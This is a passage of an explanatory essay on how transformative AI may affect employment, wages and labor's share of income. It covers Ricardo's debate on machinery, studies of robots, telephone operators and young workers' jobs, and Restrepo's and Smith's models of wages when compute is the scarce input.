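# Human work and income after transformative AI, and whether compute becomes the scarce good

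## What does transformative AI mean for work and income?

Most households live mainly on pay for their work. For most people, income from shares, rented property or a business is at most a supplement. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. The worry is that if machines can do most paid work, goods may become very cheap while many people can no longer earn the money to buy them. Economists have disagreed for about two hundred years about whether this would happen.

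### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do all or nearly all economically valuable work. Definitions differ on whether that includes physical work. *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), includes it, assuming that computer systems can control machinery wherever a job requires physical work. AI could transform the economy without being AGI in this sense, for example by taking over bookkeeping, programming and most of medicine but not boiler repair. Restrepo's definition covers what AI can do, regardless of cost, so a system that could do every job only at ten times the price of a human worker would count as AGI, though it might change the economy little.

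Most of that cost is compute, the computing power available to train or run AI. Compute comes from chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity they use. When a person asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, the request takes up a little of a chip's time, which no one else can then use.

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. A baker who closes the shop on Saturday to paint the kitchen saves a painter's fee, but the opportunity cost is the day's lost takings. Restrepo's argument that human wages would stay above zero depends on the opportunity cost of compute. Even where AI could do a job, the job would use compute that might have gone to something more valuable.

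Capital means the things people own that produce income, such as machines, buildings, land and firms. In a café, the espresso machine, the premises and the business are capital. If the café has $100 left from an hour's sales after paying for beans and milk, and $60 goes to the staff and $40 to the landlord, the bank and the owner, the labor share is 60 percent and the capital share is 40 percent. A country's labor share is the part of national income that people earn by working, and its capital share is the part that goes to owners.

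### A share that hardly moved

For a long time the national split looked much like the café's. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2016) estimated that the labor share held steady at about 62 percent from 1950 to 2001.

Economists had not expected labor's share of income to stay stable. An assumption going back to the early nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo held that it would vary with the amount and quality of the other inputs to production, as Giandrea and Sprague (2017) explain in *Estimating the US labor share*. Over the twentieth century, each worker came to have far more machinery, and production techniques changed greatly. Labor's share could stay stable only if the income from each machine, relative to a worker's pay, fell about as fast as the number of machines per worker rose. If it fell more slowly, the owners of machines would collect a growing part of total income. John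 Maynard Keynes called the stability a "bit of a miracle", a phrase the Bureau of Labor Statistics later borrowed to describe its end.

One explanation came up in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Phil Trammell, of the research organization Epoch. Labor and capital may be complements, meaning that production needs both. A second excavator is of little use without a second driver, so a firm that buys more excavators has to bid for more drivers, which raises drivers' pay.

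The labor share has fallen since 2001. It was about 56 percent by 2014 and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It is uncertain how much of this fall is real, because some income is neither clearly wages nor clearly profit. The blogger econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives the example of a spell as a self-employed musician. A musician's fee pays for the playing as well as the instrument and the van, and nobody records how much goes to each. Under one alternative treatment of such earnings, the Bureau's method accounts for at least a third and possibly half of the fall up to the mid-2010s. Imas mentioned work suggesting that the share has not fallen at all under constant accounting.

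Other measures give different levels. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports 49.6 percent for the same quarter, but that figure counts only employees' pay and benefits, as a share of gross domestic income. The Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* uses net income, which excludes the money that replaces worn-out equipment, and finds that capital receives at most 31.7 percent. It makes sense to compare each measure with its own past rather than with the others. "Roughly 60 percent" is a fair summary of labor's long-run share but somewhat high for today.

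### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo at first thought that machinery was good for everybody. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he took this back in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He sets out both views there, which makes it unusually easy to see how they differ.

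The old view was that machines would make goods cheaper without lowering wages. Suppose machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but buyers want only twice as many. Some stocking makers lose their jobs. But the capital that used to pay them still exists, and its owner, wanting a profit, will soon use it to pay workers to make something else.

Ricardo countered this with a worked example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers through the year. His profit is 10 percent, or £2,000. In a normal year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead, and ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 profit from the necessities, leaving £5,500. Together with the machine and the £7,000 in buildings and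 tools, that makes £20,000, so he is exactly as rich as before. But only the £5,500 can pay workers the following year, down from £13,000. The capitalist has no reason to mind, because his profit is intact. Ricardo said he had been wrong to assume that whenever owners' income grew, the total produce that supports workers must grow too. He now agreed with workers who believed that machinery often hurt them.

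It is unclear why Ricardo changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think events in the cotton trade are a more likely cause than any book. When machines took over spinning, the labor needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton fell from more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s to about 300 by around 1795. Cheap yarn then created a boom in weaving, which people still did by hand at home, and many former spinners became weavers. That fits Ricardo's earlier view. But after power looms arrived, handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, and this time no related trade was growing fast enough to employ them. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on poor relief, where he would have seen the evidence.

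Ricardo's contemporary J. R. McCulloch disagreed. He argued in 1821 that machines lower prices, lower prices raise demand, and the growth in production re-employs the displaced workers (*J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, 2019). Something close to this happened over the long run, though much of the new work was in other trades. Imas told Patel that Ricardo was right about the jobs of his day, which machines did take over, but wrong about employment, which in 2026 was higher among Americans of prime working age than at any time except a peak in 2000. As automated goods became cheap, people spent the money they saved on services that hardly existed in 1821.

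Imas slightly overstates the case in saying that Ricardo did not consider new jobs. In the chapter, Ricardo allows that richer owners would hire more "menial servants" and that extra saving would in time employ more people, but he does not account for the range of work that later appeared, from nursing to software. He was not wrong about his own lifetime, however. On Acemoglu and Johnson's reading of the data, average real wages in Britain were largely flat until some point in the 1830s, and new kinds of work were not widespread until after about 1850, when a weaver who was thirty in 1806 would have been in his seventies.

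### Why full automation could be different

The good outcome depended on people spending their savings from cheaper cloth on things that other people had to make. Ricardo relied on this need for human labor when he argued against discouraging machinery. He wrote that capital kept in the country must employ somebody, because machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and cannot be built without their labor.

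Trammell made the same observation about the present, telling Patel that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated. A self-checkout till replaces a cashier, but people designed it, wrote its software, mined the metal and drove the truck. Across the whole supply chain, capital's share of the value of computers and electronic products made in the United States is only about 50 percent, and has been stable. So even if a chip factory has hardly anyone on the floor, about half of the value of its products goes to workers somewhere in the supply chain.

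AGI that can also do physical work would remove this guarantee. Some goods could go from the mine to the shop without any paid human work, and the money spent on them would go only to owners. Ricardo described the extreme case in a private letter of 1821, where he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labor did, there would be "no demand for labor".

That conclusion does not follow automatically. Trammell thinks full automation of some goods could move the overall capital share either way. Labor's share could even rise if people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted and spent most of their money on things they prefer to get from a person, but it would shrink if machines kept supplying new things worth buying. Restrepo adds that compute has an opportunity cost, so a person whose work saves some of it is still worth paying. The break in the supply chain does, however,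 make the recovery after 1830 weaker evidence about AGI than it looks, because labor was then needed to produce everything.

### Four questions that people run together

When people argue about AI and work, they tend to mix up whether people have jobs, what the jobs pay, what share of all income goes to labor, and whether people have enough to live on from any source. Some of these can improve while others get worse.

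Jobs and pay can move in opposite directions. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of handloom weavers in Britain rose from 184,000 to 240,000, while their weekly earnings fell from 240 pence to 99. Pay can also rise while labor's share of income falls. In the United States in 2026, real hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent over the year to the third quarter, yet labor's share reached a record low. And some people without jobs or wages, such as a retired couple on a good pension, may live very well.

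Wages can rise while the labor share falls. In a hypothetical example, an island has 100 workers, and all amounts are in constant prices.

| | Before AI | After AI | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $10 million | $30 million | $300 million |
| Wage per worker | $60,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| All wages together | $6 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Labor share | 60% | 30% | 3% |
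| Income of owners | $4 million | $21 million | $291 million |

Between the first column and the second, each worker's wage rises by half, but labor's share of income halves because total income triples. In the last column, nobody has had a pay cut, but wages are only 3% of the island's income. Whether the islanders live well then depends on who owns the machines, which the table doesn't show. If all 100 workers own equal shares, each receives $2.91 million a year on top of wages. If two families own everything, the others live on $90,000, which is more than they used to have, but those two families can outbid them for every house with a view.

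The last column resembles the long run in Restrepo's model. As computing power grows without limit, wages settle at the value of the compute needed to do the same work, total income keeps growing, and labor's share goes to zero. Workers as a group still earn more than they did before AGI. That result assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, and it covers the sum of wages, so particular workers can lose. If land or energy is also scarce, Restrepo's proof no longer holds, though he thinks the scope for workers as a group to lose would still be limited. An economist who expects the $20,000 wage in the second column would make the same prediction about labor's share but expect a much harsher future.

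The compute thesis is one view of which assets would matter most if most income went to owners. According to this thesis, once AI can do nearly all paid work, the computing power that runs it becomes the scarce input to almost everything, and most income flows to whoever owns it. How much compute a person controls then determines their economic and social position, much as control of land did in farming societies.

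Both claims need testing. Restrepo derives something close to the first from his assumptions, but his model doesn't include social position. Computing power has also been getting cheaper for decades, which is unusual for a scarce good.

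## What has automation done to jobs and pay so far?

The compute thesis assumes AI that can do nearly all paid work, which nobody has built yet. Economists have only been able to study machines that took over some of that work. Industrial robots and automatic telephone exchanges are useful cases because enough time has passed to see what happened to the workers. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, came into wide use only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers still disagree about how many jobs it has eliminated.

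### Robots and local jobs

American carmakers bought many industrial robots after 1990, while most other industries bought few, so the robots arrived mainly where people made cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* uses this uneven spread to compare employment and wages in local labor markets that were more and less exposed to robots. It calculates each market's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry adopted.

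Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. If 60 percent of people had jobs, at an average wage of $50,000, those figures would fall to 59.8 percent and $49,790. The areas most exposed to robots had followed similar trends to other areas before 1990, which suggests that the estimates don't just reflect an existing decline in car towns. They also found that the effect of robots was distinct from those of Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and other computer equipment.

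Estimates of the jobs lost per robot differ between the area that received the robot and the country as a whole. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017) reports a local loss of 5.6 workers per robot, from an early version of the research. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* reports a national loss of 3.3, from the later version. The national figure is lower partly because robots make goods cheaper for buyers everywhere, which supports some jobs elsewhere. It is also less certain, because comparing Detroit with other cities shows only how much worse Detroit did, and estimating a national total from that requires a model of how cities trade with one another. Nearly every study of generative AI has the same problem.

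### The telephone operators

In the early 1900s, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. Cities changed over at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare young women's work in cities with and without the new equipment.

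Most of the telephone operators' jobs disappeared. Yet young women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job, because office work and lower-skilled service work grew enough to make up for the loss, partly in new occupations. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical records to follow individuals from one census to the next, and found that women who had already been operators were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation or no longer working ten years later.

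An economist who looked only at the employment rate of young women would have seen no problem. New work appeared within a generation, much sooner than it had for the handloom weavers, but in both cases it went mostly to other people.

### Fewer first jobs

Generative AI seems to be following the opposite pattern. People who already have jobs have mostly kept them, but newcomers are finding it harder to get hired.

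In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use monthly records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists sort occupations into five groups by "exposure", a score for how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. Software developers and customer service staff score high, while cleaners and manual laborers score low.

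Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while it rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent.

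Firms made this change by hiring fewer young people. Departures from exposed jobs, including layoffs, became rarer over the period. Base pay hardly changed, though ADP's figure excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in these occupations.

How people used AI also mattered. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes data on whether users hand a task over to the model or work on it together. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users often handed tasks over. There was no such pattern in occupations where people mostly used AI as an aid, and employment in those occupations rose slightly for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are good at what textbooks teach, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and less good at what people learn from years of practice.

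This has had little effect on the economy as a whole. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations rose by about 4 percent.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to it. One rival explanation is interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms hire less, and people looking for a first job suffer early. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for that sensitivity leaves the gap at about 18 percentage points, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The adjustment is imperfect because the sensitivity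 scores come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how the 2022 increases affected offices.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a bigger difference, halving the gap from 18 points to 9. The lower estimate is better if graduates have had a bad few years for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI hurts graduates because it can supply the same knowledge they do, the adjustment removes part of the effect it should isolate. Adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work together leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance.

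ADP's customers also aren't representative of the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but differ on education, health care and public administration. Some of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The finding for office industries therefore looks fairly solid, but the 19 percent shouldn't be taken as a national figure.

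Slow hiring for any reason might produce the same pattern. Meng and Chen (2026) checked this in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, using public records of employment by industry in 21 states. They examined the same AI-exposed industries around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed.

| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to late 2025 |
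|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Extra shortfall of the young in exposed industries | 15% | 18% | 16% |

The last row shows how much further employment in exposed industries fell behind other employment for young workers than for older ones. This gap is nearly the same in all three periods, so its size doesn't prove that AI caused it. But there was no recession after 2022, and employment of older workers in exposed industries held up, whereas it fell in both earlier periods. The pattern for young workers resembles that of a recession even though the economy was expanding, which needs explaining whether or not AI is the cause.

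Exposure scores are another weak point. They usually measure what a model could do in theory, so an occupation can score high even if its employers have never bought any AI. In a national household survey running to September 2026, Meng and Chen found a relative decline of about 12 percent among young workers using a theoretical score. With a score based partly on actual use, the decline was about 7 percent and statistically uncertain. Counting every combination of occupation and state equally, regardless of how many people it contained, reduced the 12 percent decline to 2 percent. The choice of score matters less in the much larger payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other scores, and young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 10 to 13 percent with each.

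### The Danish evidence

A more direct test is to compare employers that use AI with employers that don't, as Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations that include software development, journalism, accounting and teaching. They matched the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024.

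After ChatGPT's release, the pay and hours of workers who used chatbots moved in line with everyone else's, even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues, by about 9 percent where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4 percent where it did not, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed.

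Early-career employment in several AI-exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Allowing for the margin of error, AI adoption explains at most about 0.14 points of a 0.6-point drop in young workers' share of jobs.

Work changed more than pay. About 85 percent of chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks, and about 17 percent of those whose employers promoted AI had taken on entirely new ones. Teachers, for instance, now had to spot homework written by AI. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to move into a new occupation. Those who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers', but there are still too few of them to raise average earnings.

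The American and Danish results conflict less than they seem to. Both countries have fewer young people in exposed jobs, but researchers disagree about why. The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot and few used it as an agent that carries out whole tasks. Meng and Chen's household survey has hardly any gap before mid-2025 either. If firms everywhere stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, comparing adopters with non-adopters would show no difference, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge.

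Studies of individual American firms disagree about whether AI reduces entry-level hiring. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, whose work Meng and Chen discuss, found that firms adopting AI hired fewer juniors. They identified adopters from job advertisements asking for AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard think such advertisements may be a poor guide to who uses the tools. Meng and Chen also cite research linking the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

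Automation affects freelancers sooner than employees because clients can stop ordering work. On one online platform, writing jobs were down 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings were down 5.2 percent four months after ChatGPT's release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, demand for freelance machine learning programming rose 24 percent.

It has probably become harder for young people in the United States to get into office work. AI is probably part of the reason, but nobody can yet say how large a part.

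### Capability has moved faster than employment

U.S. hiring had stalled by late 2026, but employment had not collapsed. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That loss is tiny relative to the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs.

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. The count relies on company announcements, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may prefer not to mention it. It also leaves out people who were never hired, and reduced hiring accounts for most of the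 change in the payroll data. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. Building AI may therefore have employed more people so far than companies have said they laid off because of it, though someone laid off from a job like copywriting is unlikely to move into construction.

AI improved greatly over the same period. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

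This timing makes the youth employment gap harder to interpret. The shortfall in the payroll data was already 15 percent by July 2025, when AI could complete almost no freelance projects unaided. Either firms cut junior hiring because AI helped their senior staff with parts of the work, or much of the gap has other causes. The timing also means that any employment effects of the much better models of late 2026 are mostly still to come.

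Employment might lag behind for several reasons. A system that completes 41 percent of projects fails at the rest, and someone has to find out which ones. In Denmark, about 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks consisted of checking output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Firms that adjust by hiring less shrink only as fast as people leave. The index also covers only work that people can deliver online, so a system could score 100 percent without being able to do physical work such as loading luggage onto a plane.

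Reorganizing a firm can take longest of all. AT&T needed nearly a century to fully automate its telephone exchanges. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to the operators' role in the company, because almost every other part of the business had grown up around them. AT&T had to redesign itself before the switches were useful, and even then they paid off only in larger markets. Connecting a call is a narrow task, but it was hard to automate because so many other tasks were tied to it. The same may be true of a junior accountant's work. Still, AT&T's century is a poor guide to how long the lag will last this time, because a chatbot needs no new wiring and businesses have adopted AI far faster than AT&T adopted switches.

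### Forecasts from nothing to everything

Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about the next decade. Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, an extra 0.1 points would make it about 1 percent larger after ten years than without AI, and an extra 30 points would make it about thirteen times as large.

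*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts for jobs as ranging "from negligible to catastrophic". In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment is at 4.0 percent, well below that range, but the five years run until 2030. Acemoglu, by contrast, expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years.

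Most forecasters are closer to Acemoglu. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists, people with a record of accurate forecasting and the general public. The typical respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but a slow economic response, with growth of only 2.5 percent a year, against official and private forecasts of about 2 percent. Respondents also expected the share of people in the labor force to shrink only slightly, by about as much as population aging alone would explain. The survey closed in February 2026, before most of that year's models appeared.

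### The messy middle

Slow change may be harder to deal with than sudden change. In *The Messy Middle*, the policy researcher Molly Kinder argues that people in Silicon Valley tend to think about today, when the job figures are mostly fine, and about a distant future in which machines do everything and there is plenty to share. She worries about the years or decades in between. AI would have taken many of the best-paid office jobs, while airports, hospitals and building sites would still need people. The economy would not yet be rich enough to easily compensate those who had lost work.

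Her precedent is American manufacturing, which by her calculation lost about 8 million jobs over three decades while the economy as a whole added more than five times as many. The averages looked good, but many factory towns never recovered. A professional who went from $250,000 to a $50,000 service job would lose far more than a factory worker who went from $60,000 to $35,000. High earners also pay a large share of taxes, so the government would lose revenue just as more people needed help.

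Kinder doubts that sending everyone a check would work in this period. A check large enough to replace an engineer's salary would leave few people willing to clean hospital floors, and a smaller one would not satisfy the engineer. She would rather target help at those who lose their jobs. A supporter of basic income could answer that it is meant to prevent poverty, not replace a six-figure salary, but would then be conceding her point about the engineer.

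She bases her prediction on an argument about mechanism, and says the data don't yet confirm the prediction. Cheaper legal work might lead people to buy much more of it, and law firms would then keep hiring juniors. The payroll figures for young workers fit the early stages of her scenario, but a hiring slump would produce much the same figures.

### From some jobs to all jobs

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) considers futures ranging from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labor. All the evidence so far comes from the gradual end. That evidence is a good guide to the effects of further partial automation. Losses would probably be concentrated in particular places or age groups, and national averages could hide them for years.

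Like the British recovery after 1830, the operators' case is a much weaker guide to full automation. The young women who would once have become operators found office work because machines could not yet do it. There is no past example of machines that could do every job, so estimates of wages in that situation have to come from economic models.

The methods would also fail if every occupation were exposed. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared places with many robots to places with few, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed occupations with less exposed ones. If everyone's wages fell equally, there would be no gap between the groups, and an economist using these methods would find no effect.

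## Could people still earn a good wage if AI can do every job?

Economists have long used comparative advantage to explain trade between unequal partners. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it can do the task at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even if the other is better at everything. Textbooks give the example of a boss who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

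In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with a clarification in 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith applies comparative advantage to AI that is better than people at every task. In his example, a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as the doctor in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would gain $1,000 but give up $2,000, so the human doctor keeps the appointment and the AI does the engineering. Together they produce $2,200. If the AI took the appointment, they would produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor could produce elsewhere, which Smith takes to be little.

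The example works only because there isn't enough compute for both jobs. If a second gigaflop had no better use, the clinic could rent it for very little and would no longer need the doctor. Smith clarified this condition after many readers took him to mean that people would have good jobs however good AI became. He replied that he had only called this possible, and that one reason it might happen is a limit on the amount of AI that doesn't also limit people. The two limits he suggests are the supply of compute, which human brains don't use, and restrictions on the energy and land that data centers may use.

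Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but working out what they would be paid takes a fuller model. Smith is optimistic about pay as well. He writes that if income per person reached $10 million a year, rich people wouldn't think twice about paying $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Comparative advantage doesn't imply pay this high, because the doctor would still keep the appointment if her hour were worth $2.

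### A wage measured in compute

Restrepo's model starts from how much of a task gets done:

work done = L + Q/α

L is the number of people doing the task, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute it takes to do one person's work. If α is 4 for plumbing, then one plumber and 8 units of compute do the work of three plumbers. A task's α is infinite as long as nobody knows how to automate it, and AGI means that every task has a finite α.

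Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch, so a therapist's work has a high but finite α. This assumption fails if a client would refuse an AI therapist at any price. He also assumes that total compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. A task is bottleneck work if output can grow forever only if either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows forever. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, transport and science. With supplementary work, the economy can keep growing while both stay within bounds. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics as examples, though he expects the boundary to depend on what people want in the future.

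In the model, people cannot keep any bottleneck work to themselves indefinitely, even if they have a comparative advantage in it. Suppose only people repaired pipes and compute did everything else. The number of plumbers is fixed, so as the economy produced more of everything else, another hour of plumbing would become ever more valuable. The compute to replace that hour would get no more expensive, so eventually it would be worth using compute for plumbing too. This is consistent with Ricardo, whose example of two countries trading two goods implies only that at least one of them specializes. A country much larger than its partner makes both goods, as AI would do here.

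People can still do bottleneck work alongside AI. They may also keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, because enough people already do it that they cost less than the compute needed to replace them.

Once AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, people and compute become interchangeable there. Hiring a plumber whose α is 4 frees 4 units of compute for something else, so the plumber adds as much to output as 4 more units would. If all work is bottleneck work, the formula for the whole economy becomes a simple sum:

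output = A × (total compute + the compute it would take to replace every worker)

After AGI, the contributions of compute and labor add together instead of multiplying, so more compute no longer makes each worker more valuable, as it did before. In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output, so the wage is A × α, where A is the output that one more unit of compute adds and α is the amount of compute needed to do the worker's job. Someone who can do several jobs earns the most in the one that takes the most compute to replace. People in supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than A × α, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable too.

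Labor's share tends to zero because wages stay constant while compute keeps growing. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute eventually falls as compute becomes plentiful, and it settles at A. Smith, by contrast, expects AI's opportunity cost to rise without limit as society gets richer.

Smith's prediction holds up better in a second version of the model, which uses some of the compute for research. Better technology then raises the output of every worker as well as every chip, so wages rise with it. If compute grew by 20 percent a year and technology by 10 percent, wages would grow by 10 percent and output by about 30 percent. Labor's share of income would still fall toward zero, even though wages kept rising.

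It might take decades for labor's share of income to fall to 5 percent. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations per second for the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain uses, the world's computing power would have to double roughly 20 to 27 times before labor's share fell that low. It would fall sooner if AI needed less compute than a brain to do the same work.

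### A bookkeeper and a plumber

Suppose an economy has one bookkeeper and one plumber, and output is the square root of bookkeeping times plumbing. With one unit of each, output is 1. A small increase in either kind of work raises output by half as much, so each worker earns 0.5.

Now AI can do both jobs. Replacing the bookkeeper takes 1 unit of compute and replacing the plumber takes 4. With 95 units of compute, the economy has the equivalent of 100, because the bookkeeper counts as 1 unit and the plumber as 4. Output is highest when half of the total goes to each task, which produces 50 units of bookkeeping and 12.5 units of plumbing. Total output is the square root of their product, √(50 × 12.5) = 25. So 100 units of compute produce 25 units of output, and A is 0.25.

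| | Before AI | 95 units of compute | 995 units of compute | 95 units, every α halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 25 | 250 | 48.75 |
| A | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bookkeeper's wage | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plumber's wage | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All wages | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Labor share | 100% | 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

The plumber's wage doubles, the bookkeeper's halves, and together they earn a quarter more than before. Ten times as much compute makes the economy ten times as rich but changes neither wage.

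Technologists often reply to Smith that he doesn't understand how cheap AI will become. The last column addresses this by halving every α, which means that AI needs half as much compute for any job. The plumber now saves only 2 units of compute, but each unit produces twice as much, so the wage stays at 1. In this model, a wage depends on how hard a job is to automate compared with other jobs. If AI became better only at plumbing, so that the plumber's α fell from 4 to 1, both workers would earn 0.5, which is half the plumber's previous wage.

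### Why total wages would not fall

Total wages didn't rise in this example by luck. Restrepo's proof that they cannot fall below their pre-AGI level uses an imaginary "no-AGI zone".

Suppose 1 percent of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, move to the zone and work as people did before AGI. The model assumes constant returns to scale, so they can produce 1 percent of what everyone used to produce, which equals 1 percent of total wages before AGI. The main economy loses what these workers were adding, which in a competitive market equals their pay, or 1 percent of total wages now. If the zone produced more than the main economy lost, someone could profit by setting it up, and in a competitive economy someone would already have done so. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before. In the example, the bookkeeper and the plumber would produce 1 in the zone, and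 the economy they left would lose 1.25.

The gain comes from the difference in how much compute it takes to replace each job. If both took the same amount, each worker would earn 0.5, as before. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, wages return to their original level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If the mix differs, both groups gain from trade and natives' total wages rise, though natives whose skills most resemble the immigrants' may lose.

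So the proof is no comfort to the bookkeeper, and it no longer holds if tools, land or energy are scarce too.

### Gradual and sudden losses

The path to this outcome can be smooth or brutal, depending on whether compute or algorithms are in short supply.

If compute is the bottleneck, wages change gradually. Suppose AI can do both bookkeeping and plumbing from the start, but there is hardly any compute. The first units all go to bookkeeping, which takes less compute to replace. As compute grows from 0 to 3 units, the bookkeeper's wage falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while the plumber's rises from 0.5 to 1, and total wages rise throughout. Using AI for plumbing becomes worthwhile only at that point, when the plumber already earns exactly what the replacement would cost, so the plumber's wage doesn't drop.

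If algorithms are missing, compute is plentiful but nobody knows how to use it for a particular job. The table shows what happens with 95 units of compute when AI learns bookkeeping before plumbing.

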